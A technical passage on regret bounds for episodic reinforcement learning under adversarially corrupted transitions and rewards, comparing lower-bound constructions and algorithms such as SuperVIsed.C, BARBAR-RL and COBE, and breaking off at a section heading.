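If the adversary changes one next-state distribution at step h by a total variation distance of δ, the expected value shifts by at most δ(H − h), because H − h steps remain. At the first step this bound is almost δH, whereas changing one reward by δ shifts the value by at most δ. The attack in the three-state example attains the δ(H − h) bound.

If the adversary changes several steps, a result called the simulation lemma bounds the combined effect. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to measure how far an agent can misjudge a policy when it has only an imperfect model of its environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for episodes of H steps. If two processes differ by at most ε in every reward and by at most δ in every next-state distribution, the values of any policy in the two processes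 differ by at most

εH + δH(H − 1)/2.

The proof compares the two values one step at a time. At step h they can differ by ε because of the reward, by δ(H − h) because of the next state, and by the difference accumulated over later steps. Summing δ(H − h) over h = 1, …, H gives the second term.

This bound is accurate for small changes and too high for large ones. Lobel and Parr take two absorbing states, one with reward 1 per step and the other with reward 0, and change the transitions so that the learner moves from the first to the second with probability δ at every step. With H = 100 and δ = 0.01, the lemma's bound on the loss is 49.5, and the actual loss is 36.6. With δ = 0.1 the bound is 495, although the total reward in an episode is at most 100, and the actual loss is 90. The bound is too high because it adds the full probability δ of leaving the first state at every step, even though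 a learner that has already left cannot leave again. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their work for the claim that the lemma's dependence on the horizon is structurally tight, which is right only when the changes are small.

An adversary with a fixed budget therefore does the most damage by corrupting a few transitions early in the episode. The leak of 0.1 at each of 100 steps uses 10 units of total variation and reduces the value by 90, or 9 per unit. Sending the learner to the wrong absorbing state at the first step uses one unit and reduces the value by up to 99.

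Changing a transition matters only if the learner reaches it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma in which the total variation is averaged over the state-action pairs the policy visits. Changing a transition that the policy reaches once in 100 episodes therefore has about a hundredth of the effect of changing one it reaches every episode, even though a budget such as C_p counts the change in full.

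### The hiding argument with two budgets

Corrupted transitions and corrupted rewards also affect regret differently. The following calculation extends the hiding argument from the tabular lower bound and is a derivation, not a published theorem.

There are again N candidate pairs, and the learner can reach any of them in the first half of the episode. Every pair leads to a state that pays nothing, except that the good pair has a probability δ of leading to a state that pays 1 per step for the remaining H/2 steps. The good pair is therefore worth δH/2 and the others nothing. Whenever the learner tries the good pair, a strong adversary removes its chance of success, at a price of δ in total variation. A budget of B lasts for B/δ tries, so the learner must try each pair more than B/δ times before it can rule it out. Each try of a wrong pair loses δH/2, and the cost of ruling out one wrong pair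 is at least

(B/δ) × (δH/2) = BH/2.

In the version with corrupted rewards, the good pair gives an immediate reward of δ and nothing later. Hiding one try again uses δ of the budget, so the budget again lasts for B/δ tries, but each wrong try adds only δ to the regret. Ruling out a wrong pair therefore adds (B/δ) × δ = B to the regret.

| With H = 100, δ = 0.1 and B = 10 | Corrupted transitions | Corrupted rewards |
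|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the good pair | 0.1 chance of earning 50 | 0.1 immediately |
| Price of hiding one try | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tries the budget can hide | 100 | 100 |
| Loss from one try of a wrong pair | 5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of ruling out one wrong pair | 500 | 10 |

On average, the learner rules out half of the other pairs before finding the good one, so with 100 candidates the average regret is at least 24,750 in the first case and 495 in the second. N can be of order SA, as in the tree, as long as the learner can reach the leaves within H/2 steps. Against a strong adversary, the regret is then at least of order SA × H × C_p for corrupted transitions and SA × C_r for corrupted rewards, if there are enough episodes for the search.

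The size of δ cancels out, so a subtle attack is as effective per unit of budget as an obvious one, though it takes more episodes. The subtle attack may also be hard to distinguish from chance. If the wrong pairs led to the rewarding state half the time and the good pair slightly more often, the learner would need on the order of 1/δ² tries per pair to tell them apart even without an adversary. In the example, that is about 100 tries, which is also the number the adversary can corrupt. Corruption therefore raises the regret substantially in such a problem only when B is well above 1/δ.

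An adversary that can corrupt only rewards also cannot gain the factor H by attacking the rewarding state. Each time the learner reaches that state, the adversary must use H/2 of corruption to erase the H/2 in rewards and make the visit look worthless. The learner reaches the state on a fraction δ of its tries of the good state-action pair, so the average corruption per try is δH/2, exactly the value the adversary hides. The learner also still sees which state it reached.

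The factor H appears even when the adversary cannot see the learner's action. A weak adversary, which must choose its corruption before the learner acts, can remove the good pair's chance of success in B/δ consecutive episodes. During those episodes the learner learns nothing about which pair is good and loses nearly δH/2 per episode, for a total close to BH/2. If the adversary attacks an immediate reward in the same way, the learner loses only about B. As with bandits, the loss no longer depends on the number of candidates.

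If the budget counts corrupted episodes, however, corrupting transitions and corrupting rewards do the same damage per unit of budget. By corrupting one episode, the adversary can either redirect the learner or erase all reward from the rewarding state, and either choice hides a value of up to H/2. The factor of H in such a bound comes only from the maximum total reward in an episode.

### The same factor in published bounds

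None of the published tabular lower bounds isolates the factor H in front of C_p. Wu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both assume that the total reward per episode is at most about 1, which removes the factor. Chen and colleagues count reward and transition corruption separately because they consider transitions the main difficulty, but their summary bounds omit H and so don't show how differently the two kinds of corruption affect regret.

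An upper bound does show the pattern. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, study a weak adversary that sets all losses and transitions before the first episode, knowing the learner's algorithm. Their first algorithm knows C_p, and its regret on the corrupted benchmark is, up to logarithms, of order

HS√(AK) + HS⁴A + HS⁴A × C_p.

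The upper bound has a factor H on the transition corruption and no term for corrupted losses. Here S counts the states of all steps together. The factor S⁴A is far larger than anything the hiding argument gives against a weak adversary, so the bound is probably not tight. An upper bound also cannot prove that the factor H is necessary.

The simulation lemma allows us to translate this result to the clean benchmark. In each episode the value of a fixed policy differs between the true and the corrupted process by at most c_r(k) + (H − 1)c_p(k)/2, since c_p uses the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation. The comparison policy and the learner's policy can each shift by this much, so the two kinds of regret differ by at most

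2C_r + (H − 1)C_p.

Adding this to the bound of Jin and colleagues introduces a corrupted-loss term with no factor of H and does not change the order of the transition term.

Wei and colleagues define corruption so that a transition change of total variation v counts as Hv. A reward change of ε on the usual scale of 0 to 1 counts as only ε, because their smaller reward scale cancels the multiplication by H. A regret bound that is linear in their C therefore already includes the factor H for transition changes.

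Some powers of H in upper bounds come from the analysis of an algorithm rather than from the harm a corrupted transition can do. One corrupted episode can change that episode's reward by at most H, but the tabular guarantee of Lykouris and colleagues has a factor of H³ on C√(SAT) and H⁶ on further terms in C and C². The extra powers are not known to be necessary.

Schlisselberg and colleagues point out that all the known bounds in terms of total corruption become linear in K if a single state or step is fully adversarial in every episode. Such an attack can add 2 to C_p per episode. A term of order H × C_p can then exceed HK, the most the learner could lose, so the bound guarantees nothing.

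### One hidden choice at every step

The lower bound of Ye and colleagues contains a factor of H because the learner faces a separate problem at each step. The factor cannot come from reward lost over the remaining steps, since the total reward in an episode is at most 1.

The process has four states, x₀ to x₃, and d actions. The learner starts in x₀, and at each step it stays there with probability 1 − 1/H and moves to x₁ with probability 1/H. Its action matters only in x₁. One action there, which differs from step to step, leads to x₂ with probability 3/4 and to x₃ with probability 1/4, while all others reverse these probabilities. Both x₂ and x₃ are absorbing. The only reward is 1 for being in x₂ at the last step, so a wrong choice in x₁ loses 1/2 on average.

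Each episode reaches x₁ at most once, at a random step. Let a*_h be the best action in x₁ at step h. The learner cannot use what it learns about a*_5 to guess a*_6, so it faces a separate bandit problem with d actions at every step from 2 to H − 1.

The adversary is strong and has a budget of C_step at each step, measured in probability ratios at the pairs the learner visits. Whenever the learner takes a*_h in x₁ at step h, the adversary lowers its success probability from 3/4 to 1/4 to match all the others. Each change uses 2 units of the budget, as in the three-state example, so at each step the adversary can hide the best action for C_step/2 tries.

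Theorem 4.2 of Ye and colleagues states that, for d ≥ 2, H ≥ 3 and a known C_step, and for K at least of order dHC_step + H², any algorithm can be made to have an expected regret of at least

(H − 2)(d − 1)C_step/64.

The condition on K ensures that the learner visits x₁ often enough at each step. The learner is in x₁ at a given step from 2 to H − 1 with probability at least 1/(eH), so K episodes contain at least K/(eH) visits at that step on average. Ye and colleagues use a concentration inequality to show that, if K > edHC_step + 2e²H² log(1/η), there are at least dC_step/2 visits with probability at least 1 − η, and they set η = 1/32.

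### Repairing the count

Two inferences in the published proof are invalid. The proof compares the learner's behaviour over the first dC_step/2 visits to x₁ at a given step with a null process, in which all d actions succeed with probability 1/4. The first inference is that at least half of the actions have an expected number of tries below C_step/2. This fails if the learner tries all actions equally often, because each then has an expected count of exactly C_step/2. The second is that, by Markov's inequality, each of these actions is tried fewer than C_step/2 times with probability at least 1/2. Markov's inequality guarantees that probability only if the expected count is at most C_step/4.

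Restricting the argument to the first dC_step/8 visits repairs it. In the null process, the expected counts of the d actions then average C_step/8. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an action is tried at least C_step/2 times is at most its expected count divided by C_step/2, and this bound averages 1/4 over the actions. If the best action is drawn at random, the adversary therefore runs out of budget during these visits with probability at most 1/4. Until the budget runs out, the learner chooses as it would in the null process, where it picks a randomly drawn action on a fraction 1/d of visits on average.

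The expected fraction of visits with a wrong choice is thus at least 1 − 1/d − 1/4. Each wrong choice loses 1/2, so the regret at this step is at least

(1/2) × (dC_step/8) × (3/4 − 1/d) = (3d − 4)C_step/64,

which is at least (d − 1)C_step/32 when d ≥ 2. The lemma in the paper claims twice as much, (d − 1)C_step/16, but the final proof uses only (d − 1)C_step/32 for each step. Subtracting the small loss for the chance of too few visits and adding up the H − 2 steps gives the theorem with its constant of 1/64 intact.

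That constant is loose. For H = 10, d = 10, C_step = 40 and K = 16,000, which just meets the condition, the theorem guarantees a regret of at least 45. The adversary can hide 20 tries at each step, so the exact count over pairs of actions from the tabular lower bound gives an average of at least (d − 1)(20 + 1)/2 = 94.5 wrong choices per step. Each wrong choice adds 1/2 to the regret, so over eight steps the regret is at least 378.

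### What remains of H when the steps share a budget

In this example the adversary has a corruption budget of 40 at each of eight steps, 320 in total, and the guaranteed regret of 45 is (d − 1)/64 times that total. In general the adversary can use (H − 2)C_step over the steps it attacks, so the theorem gives a regret lower bound of order d times the total budget. Ye and colleagues' upper bound for their algorithm CR-OMLE has a corruption term of the same order, HdC_step, with corruption also measured per step.

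Suppose the adversary instead has a single budget B for all steps. If it divides B equally, each step gets about B/H, and the regret over all steps is of order dB. If it spends everything on one step, the learner soon solves the others, and the regret is again of order dB. The factor H in the process that Ye and colleagues constructed therefore comes entirely from giving the adversary a budget of B at each of the H steps.

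The factor returns under a shared budget if the process is changed slightly, though this is a separate derivation and not part of their paper. In x₁ at every step, let one known safe action succeed with probability 1/2 and the other d − 1 actions with probability 1/4. In this base world the learner should always play the safe action, and the adversary does nothing. For each step h and each risky action i, there is also a world in which i succeeds with probability 3/4 at step h. There the adversary spends the whole budget B on making this probability look like 1/4, which is enough to disguise B/2 tries.

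Suppose that in the base world the learner tries some risky action i at some step h at most B/4 times on average. By Markov's inequality, in the world where this action is best the disguise lasts through all K episodes with probability at least 1/2. The learner then loses at least 1/4 on almost every visit to x₁ at step h, and its regret grows in proportion to K/H. To avoid this, it has to try every risky action more than B/4 times at every step. Each try loses 1/4 in the base world, so the regret there is at least

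(H − 2)(d − 1) × (B/4) × (1/4) = (H − 2)(d − 1)B/16.

When K is of order H²dB or more, any learner has regret of at least order HdB in at least one world. With H = 10, d = 10 and B = 40, the lower bound is 180, while the original process gives a lower bound of only 5.6 for a shared budget of 40. The learner incurs this regret in a world with no corruption, because it has to guard against an adversary that could have concentrated its budget on any of the 72 combinations of step and risky action.

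Adding a safe action to every state also corrects a conclusion about states in the discussion of the tabular lower bound. There, corruption added only about AC/2 to the regret of a learner that started in a random state. With a safe action in every state, the learner has to test all the other actions in every state against the full budget, and corruption adds regret of order SAC. The tree is therefore one way to obtain the factor S, but the factor can also arise when the learner can't choose which state it visits.

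### Paying for states the learner never reaches

The budget in Ye and colleagues' theorem counts only corruption that the learner encounters, while C_p also counts corruption that it doesn't encounter. This makes no difference for a strong adversary, because it corrupts only what the learner has just tried.

If the adversary instead sees the learner's policy but has to set the transitions before the episode begins, it does not know when chance will move the learner to x₁. To disguise the best action at step h, it must corrupt the transition in every episode in which the policy would take that action in x₁ at that step, although the learner arrives there at that step in only one episode out of H to eH. Each useful disguise therefore takes about H times as much corruption, and the regret falls by a factor of H.

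| Budget | When the adversary acts | Regret in the original process | Regret with a safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_step at each step, charged where the learner goes | After the action | HdC_step | HdC_step |
| B for all steps, charged where the learner goes | After the action | dB | HdB |
| B for all steps, charged everywhere | After the action | dB | HdB |
| B for all steps, charged everywhere | After seeing the policy, before the episode | dB/H | dB |

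The entries are lower bounds up to constants, and they hold when the total reward in an episode is at most 1 and the number of episodes is large enough. If x₂ instead gives reward 1 at every remaining step, a wrong choice loses about H/4 on average instead of 1/2, and every entry grows by a factor of H. A strong adversary with a shared budget can then force a regret of order H²dB. One factor of H comes from the steps remaining after a transition, and the other from the number of steps at which the learner must learn a separate choice. If the transition rule is the same at every step, what the learner finds out about x₁ at one step applies at all the others, so only the first factor remains.

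## How exploration suffers when the data are corrupted

In the constructions so far, the learner could easily reach the states it needed to test. The tree's transitions are deterministic, and in the four-state process of Ye and colleagues, chance alone brings the learner to x₁. In a bandit, the learner can try any action in any round, but in an MDP it can study a state only by following a policy that reaches it, and it usually has to compute that policy from its estimates of earlier transitions. If an adversary has distorted those estimates, the learner may stop collecting the data that would correct them.

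### Optimism and a blocked door

Standard optimistic algorithms, which add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, rely on the first episodes for exploration. Lykouris and colleagues note that an adversary can put all its corruption in those episodes and cause irreversible damage.

Suppose the start state has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 1/2 and ends the episode. Without corruption, "door" always leads to a room where the learner can get a reward of 1, but the adversary sends the learner to a dead end whenever it takes the door. Let K be 1,000,000, let the bonus after n tries be √(2 ln K / n), and suppose the learner already knows that the dead end gives no reward. Since the learner has only seen the door lead to the dead end, it values the door at √(27.6/n). This falls below 1/2 at n = 111, while its value for "safe" never does. The learner therefore takes the door at most 111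 times and loses 1/2 in almost every episode, about 500,000 in total, although the adversary has corrupted only about one episode in 9,000. A weak adversary can do this too, because the learner does not randomise.

The same attack works on a single action of a bandit, but in an MDP it also keeps the learner from exploring the states behind the door. If the room led to a hundred more states, the learner would have no data on any of them. Their bonuses would still be as large as possible but would have no effect, because the learner would estimate that it had no chance of reaching those states.

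A bonus enlarged by C/n, as in CR-MVP, prevents this if the learner knows C. The first corruption-robust bandit algorithm, for learners that do not know C, instead used action elimination. The learner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action, drops an action when its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, and picks at random among the rest. A weak adversary then cannot know in advance which action the learner will pick in an episode.

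### Random choice at every step

Lykouris and colleagues prove that directly extending action elimination to MDPs fails, even without corruption. Their theorem covers algorithms that keep lower and upper bounds on the value of taking each action in each state at each step and acting optimally afterwards. At every step, these algorithms choose uniformly and independently among the actions that the bounds do not rule out. For every MDP with the given states, actions and horizon, there must also be a probability of at least 1/2 that the bounds are correct in all episodes and no optimal action is dropped.

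The instance is a combination lock with a chain of H states and a sink that the learner cannot leave. In each chain state, action 1 leads to the next state in the chain and every other action leads to the sink. The only reward is 1, for taking action 1 in the last state of the chain, so the learner earns nothing unless it chooses correctly H times in a row.

The proof compares the lock with a copy that has no reward. In the copy, every action is worth 0, so all actions are optimal and a learner with correct bounds cannot rule any of them out. It chooses uniformly among all A actions at every step, so it plays the full combination with probability A^(−H) per episode. Over K ≤ A^H/4 episodes, the chance that it ever does so is at most 1/4. The bounds are correct throughout with probability at least 1/2, so with probability at least 1/4 the learner rules out nothing and never plays the combination.

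The real lock looks exactly like the copy until the learner plays the combination, so this event has the same probability there. When it occurs, the learner loses 1 − A^(−H), which is at least 1/2, in each episode. Its expected regret is therefore at least

K/8 for every K ≤ A^H/4.

At the end of this range the regret is at least A^H/32, which is exponential in the horizon. With two actions and 22 steps, the range covers more than a million episodes, so at K = 1,000,000 the learner's regret is at least 125,000 in a noiseless problem with 23 states. An optimistic learner that knew the transitions were deterministic and the sink gave no reward would try each wrong action at most once, so its regret would be at most H(A − 1) = 22.

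The theorem applies only to learners that choose uniformly among the remaining actions. It holds however they compute their bounds, even if the same bounds would give low regret to a learner that followed the highest upper bound. In a bandit, uniform choice tests each remaining action with probability at least 1/A, but in the lock the learner must choose correctly at all H steps of an attempt.

### Handing over within an episode

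The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, SuperVIsed.C, combines elimination with optimism and runs about log K base learners in parallel. Learner ℓ is designed to withstand 2^ℓ corrupted episodes and receives data from at most about one in 2^ℓ episodes. If 1,000 episodes are corrupted, learner 10 receives at most one episode in 1,024, so on average less than one corrupted episode reaches it. This holds only if the adversary cannot see the random draw that assigns episodes to learners. Otherwise, it could corrupt exactly the episodes that go to learner 10.

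Each learner passes a list of plausible actions to the next, less robust learner. Every learner follows its own optimistic policy within its list instead of choosing at random. The algorithm recomputes the lists in each episode, so a mistake caused by early corruption need not be permanent.

The lists help only in states where the more robust learners have some data, and a misled learner may go to states they would never visit. SuperVIsed.C therefore starts each episode with learner 1 and, at every step, switches to a more robust learner with small probability. Once a learner takes control, it keeps it until the end of the episode with probability at least 1/e. Learner 10 therefore sometimes takes over in states that the misled learners have reached, and observes what its own optimistic policy earns from there.

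The analysis uses a visitation ratio ρ to measure how much exploration suffers. The ratio compares the algorithm with a policy that copies it up to some step and then switches to the supervising learner's optimistic policy. ρ is the largest ratio, over all later state-action pairs, of how often this policy visits the pair to how often the algorithm does. The loss in an episode is at most about ρH times the uncertainty along the algorithm's path, as measured by the bonuses.

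In the lock, an optimistic policy that plays the combination always reaches the last state-action pair, while uniform choice reaches it with probability A^(−H), so the ratio ρ is A^H. SuperVIsed.C can follow the same route as the optimistic policy with only one handover. For the learners that C corrupted episodes can mislead, Lykouris and colleagues bound ρ by 4eCH log₂(2C). With two actions, H = 50 and C = 1,000, this bound is about 6 million, compared with a ρ of about 10^15 for uniform choice.

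### Where the corruption terms come from

The bound on ρ also determines how the regret of SuperVIsed.C depends on C. Apart from powers of H and logarithms, the regret is

(C + 1) × (√(SAK) + S²A + SAC).

The factor C + 1 comes from the handovers. The first learner with reliable bounds takes over in only about one episode in C, so the algorithm needs about C times as many episodes to resolve the same uncertainty. The handovers also produce the C² term, because the bonuses that allow for corruption add up to about SAC, as in CR-MVP, and ρ multiplies them by C again.

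Chen and colleagues removed the product of C and √K from the regret bound. Their algorithm for the weak adversary, BARBAR-RL, treats every policy as an arm of a bandit and never drops one for good. In each epoch it tries a policy about 1/Δ² times, where Δ is the estimated gap between that policy and the best one, so it can correct an early mistake later. The 22-step lock has 2^506 deterministic policies, far too many to try separately. A subroutine called EstAll therefore stores the outcomes observed at each state-action pair and uses them to simulate all policies. If the simulations of a policy fail too often because the data for a pair have run out, the learner runs that policy in the real environment. This roughly doubles the data for that pair, so the learner has to run only about SA policies, up to a logarithmic factor. The computation still grows with the number of policies.

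Corrupted transitions can prevent a policy from reaching the pair whose data it should replenish. EstAll then fails to finish in the allotted time, and the learner discards the data and starts the epoch again. Chen and colleagues describe the attack behind the worst term in their bound. The adversary first distorts the value estimates in an epoch without being noticed, and then forces restarts in the next one. After every restart the learner chooses policies from the same distorted estimates. Each restart costs the adversary some transition corruption, so there can be at most about C_p of them, and each can cost the learner about C_p + C_r. This gives the product C_p(C_p + C_r). Corrupted rewards alone cannot force a restart, because EstAll runs out of data only when the learner fails to reach a state, and the bound is linear in C_r when C_p is 0. With all its factors except logarithms, the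 corruption part of the bound is

S²A²H²C_p + SAC_r + C_p²/H + C_pC_r/H².

Chen and colleagues left open whether regret linear in C_p was possible. Wei and colleagues achieved it by separating exploration from the problem of the unknown budget. Their algorithm, COBE, runs several copies of an optimistic method that works for a known budget, such as UCBVI with enlarged bonuses, with assumed budgets of 2^k, 2^(k+1) and so on. In each episode, one copy chooses every action, and each copy learns only from the episodes it controls, so no copy depends on another to reach a state.

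COBE picks the copies at random with probabilities of just over 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The copy that assumes a budget of 2^(k+1) runs in about a quarter of the episodes and is exposed to about a quarter of the corruption, so it has to allow for only about 2^(k+1)/4 = 2^k/2. The same calculation gives about 2^k/2 for every copy, so a copy that assumes a larger budget does not have to be more cautious.

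COBE tests whether an assumed corruption budget is too low by estimating the total reward each copy would have collected if it had run in every episode. The estimate is the copy's actual reward divided by the share of episodes in which it ran. If one copy's estimate falls below another's by more than its regret guarantee allows, the smallest assumed budget must be too low, so COBE drops that budget and restarts with k increased by 1.

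The starting value of k keeps the cost of this test from multiplying √K by C. COBE begins with 2^k of about √(K/(SA)), because preparing for that much corruption costs no more than the noise does. The copy whose assumption is about right, with a budget near C, runs in a share of about 2^k/C of the episodes. Scaling up its earnings magnifies its noise to about √(SAK × C/2^k). With this starting value, the expression under the root is at most √(SAK) × SAC, so the noise is at most the geometric mean of √(SAK) and SAC and cannot exceed their average. For tabular problems the total regret is of order

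√(SAK) + S²A + SAC,

apart from powers of H and logarithms, and COBE does not need to know C.

This guarantee assumes a weak adversary, which cannot see which copy is in control. An adversary that saw this could use its whole corruption budget on that copy, instead of having the corruption spread across all the copies.

### The bounds at a million episodes

The table gives the bounds at K = 1,000,000, leaving out S, A, H, constants and logarithms. The bound from Chen and colleagues is computed with C_p = C and C_r = 0. If the rewards in each episode add up to at most 1, regret cannot exceed 1,000,000. The third row is a bound from Wei and Luo's work on environments that change over time, as cited by Wei and colleagues.

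| Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues: (1 + C)√K + C² | 11,100 | 111,000 | 2,001,000 |
| Chen and colleagues: √K + (1 + C_p)(C_p + C_r) | 1,110 | 11,100 | 1,002,000 |
| Wei and Luo: √K + C^(1/3) K^(2/3) | 22,500 | 47,400 | 101,000 |
| Wei and colleagues: √K + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

With 1,000 corrupted episodes, one in a thousand, the first two bounds exceed the largest possible loss, so they guarantee nothing. The bound of Wei and Luo is below that loss but fifty times as large as the bound of Wei and colleagues. If the 1,000 units of corruption affected only rewards, the bound of Chen and colleagues would match that of Wei and colleagues, at 2,000. Restoring S = 11 and A = 10 raises the bound of Wei and colleagues to about 122,000, still well below a million.

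Any learner facing both noise and a weak adversary must incur regret of order at least √K + C. COBE matches this bound up to factors of S, A, H and logarithms, so the factor C multiplying √K in the bound of Lykouris and colleagues comes from their algorithm or its analysis. The same is true of the C_p² term in the bound of Chen and colleagues when the adversary is weak. When the budget is unknown, a quadratic term is unavoidable only against a strong adversary.

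The bound of Lykouris and colleagues remains useful when the best actions are clearly better than the rest. Its √(SAK) term can be replaced by a gap complexity G, the sum of the inverses of the value gaps between actions, which grows only logarithmically with K when logarithmic factors are included. G is about SAH² in the combination lock. A variant of COBE has regret of order min(1/Δ, √K) + C, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. G is never larger than 1/Δ and can be much smaller. For example, if the learner reaches some state in only one episode in 1,000, a mistake there that loses 1 unit of reward lowers the policy's value by 1/1,000. 1/Δ is then at least 1,000, but the mistake adds only about H to G. Wei and colleagues leave open whether regret of order min(G, √K) + C is possible.

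### Does the match extend to S and A?

COBE's corruption term SAC matches the lower bound of Wu and colleagues only in form, because that bound requires a strong adversary. COBE could in principle do better than its own bound against a weak adversary, but the following derivation, which is not from the paper, indicates that it does not.

In the tree with N leaf-action pairs, only one pair gives a reward of 1, and there is no noise. The copy with the smallest assumed budget runs in more than half of the episodes, and its past data determine its next choice. A weak adversary that knows the algorithm and which copy ran in each past episode can therefore predict when this copy will next test the good pair. Once that test is the copy's next choice, the adversary disguises the pair in every episode until the copy has tested it, which takes fewer than two episodes on average. An optimistic copy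 that has received only zero rewards tries all pairs about equally often, because the least-tried pair has the largest bonus. It therefore makes about N − 1 tries of zero-reward pairs between two tests of the good pair.

Each corrupted episode thus adds at least about (N − 1)/2 to the regret, so the total is at least about (N − 1)C/2 if K is large enough. If other copies find the good pair and their rewards cause COBE to restart, the adversary does the same to the new copy that runs most often. With N = 100 and C = 1,000, the regret is at least about 49,500, while noise alone would cause about √(NK) = 10,000 over a million episodes.

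COBE therefore does incur the factor SA, although no known lower bound shows that every learner facing a weak adversary must. COBE randomises over which copy to run, but each copy's choices are predictable. To avoid the factor, a learner would also have to randomise over the state-action pairs it tests, as adversarial bandit algorithms do, and still reach distant states often enough to learn about them. The simplest approach, choosing at random at every step, fails on the combination lock.

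## Corrupted rewards with reliable transitions

When the adversary can change only the rewards, a learner can randomise as adversarial bandit algorithms do and still reach distant states. The transitions are the same in every episode, so what the learner finds out about reaching a state stays true. Against a weak adversary, regret on the corrupted benchmark is of order √K however large C_r is. Regret on the clean benchmark still includes a term proportional to C_r.

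### One occupancy measure per policy

When transitions are fixed, a policy π has the same occupancy measure q^π in every episode, whatever the adversary does to the rewards. The policy's value in episode k is the sum of q^π(s, a) × r_k(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where r_k is the reward function in that episode.

Here and in the rest of this section, S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur.

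This value is linear in the rewards, so a policy's total over K episodes depends only on the sum of the K reward tables. The best fixed policy for the corrupted sequence is therefore the best policy for the average of these tables.

Following Zimin and Neu, Jin and Luo (2020), in *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition*, treat the problem as online linear optimisation. In each episode the learner picks a point q_k from the set of possible occupancy measures, the adversary picks a reward vector r_k, and the learner earns their inner product. Linear equations define the set by requiring that the probabilities at each step add up to 1 and that the probability of arriving in a state equal the total probability of the actions taken there. To recover a policy, the learner divides q(s, a) by the probability of being in s. The 22-step combination lock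 has 2^506 deterministic policies, but an occupancy measure for it consists of only 1,012 numbers.

The method needs fixed transitions because if the transitions change between episodes, even a fixed comparison policy has a different occupancy measure in each one, as Schlisselberg and colleagues point out.

### Why C_r drops out

Papers on this problem usually work with losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. As in adversarial bandits, the learner divides each loss it observes by the probability of observing it, here q_k(s, a), and records 0 for every state-action pair it did not visit. Zimin and Neu's method picks the occupancy measure q that minimises the total estimated loss so far plus a penalty of Σ q ln q divided by a learning rate η. The penalty favours occupancy measures that spread their probability evenly.

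Spreading probability evenly over state-action pairs, rather than over the actions in each state, solves the exploration problem of the lock. Before any data arrive, the penalty alone determines the policy. In the 22-step lock, the most even occupancy measure takes the learner to the last state of the chain in nearly one episode in five, whereas choosing uniformly between the two actions gets there about once in two million episodes.

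The regret has two parts. The penalty holds the learner back by at most H ln(SA/H)/η over the whole run. Noise in the estimates adds at most η times the sum of q_k(s, a) × (estimate)² in each episode. The learner visits a pair with probability q_k(s, a), and the squared estimate is then at most 1/q_k(s, a)², so each pair contributes at most q × q × 1/q² = 1 on average. With SA pairs and K episodes, the regret is at most

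H ln(SA/H)/η + ηSAK,

which the best choice of η reduces to 2√(HSAK ln(SA/H)). The calculation uses nothing about the losses except that they lie between 0 and 1, so C_r does not appear.

The bound of order √K assumes that the adversary fixes the losses before the learner draws its actions. Suppose a bandit has A actions that all give reward 1, and a strong adversary sets the reward of the chosen action to 0 in C_r episodes. The learner earns nothing in those episodes. Some action was chosen in at most C_r/A of them, so always playing that action would have earned at least (1 − 1/A)C_r there. The regret on the corrupted benchmark is therefore at least (1 − 1/A)C_r, and the bound of order √K holds only against a weak adversary.

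### The rates in late 2026

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with K.

| Transitions | Rewards the learner sees | Best upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | All, after each episode | H√K | H√K |
| Known | Only those on its path | √(HSAK) | √(HSAK) |
| Unknown | All, after each episode | √(H³SAK) | H√(SAK) |
| Unknown | Only those on its path | The smaller of HS√(AK) and H^(5/2)√(SAK) | H√(SAK) |

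For unknown transitions and bandit feedback, the best known rate from 2020 until late 2026 was HS√(AK), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √S. The learner needs 1/q_k(s, a) for its estimates but cannot compute it without the transition probabilities. The older methods bound this quantity using data from past episodes, and the uncertainty in those data produces the extra √S.

Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, removed the factor by estimating 1/q_k(s, a) from later episodes. If a policy visits a pair with probability 1/20, the next visit takes 20 episodes on average, so the length of the wait is an estimate of 1/q. The learner's policy changes during the wait, so the learner accepts each later episode only with a certain probability, equal to half the ratio of the old policy's chance of choosing the actions on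 the path to the new policy's chance. The transition probabilities cancel from this ratio because they are the same in both episodes. The accepted paths are then distributed as if the old policy had produced them. Because of the half in the acceptance probability, each later episode in the example counts as a visit with probability 1/40, and the learner halves its waiting time to compensate.

Using the estimates late adds regret of the same order as their noise, up to a factor of H. Pairs that the policy rarely visits would take too long to estimate, so the learner skips them and adds a bonus to cover the error.

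The full bound of Kulkarni and colleagues is H^(5/2)√(SAK) + H⁴S²A. Its leading term is smaller than the older bound, HS√(AK), only if S exceeds H³, which for H = 10 means more than 100 states per step on average. With H = 10, S = 4,000 and A = 10, the new leading term is half the older bound, but H⁴S²A alone exceeds the older bound until K reaches about 160 trillion. The result settles how regret grows with S for very long runs, but the older bound remains the better guarantee for shorter ones.

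A learner that sees every reward after each episode can come closer to the lower bound. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour (2026), in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, reached regret of √(H³SAK) in this setting, which is a factor of √H above the bound. They also show that an algorithm for known transitions with regret of order H√K would close this gap, provided that its policy at each step uses only information about later steps.

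The lower bound H√(SAK) is the rate for uncorrupted problems. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) observe in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* that it holds even if the learner sees every reward, because the regret comes from learning the transitions. Letting a weak adversary rewrite every reward in every episode therefore raises the regret on the corrupted benchmark by at most a factor of √S or H^(3/2), whichever is smaller, and possibly by only a constant factor.

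### When one action is clearly better

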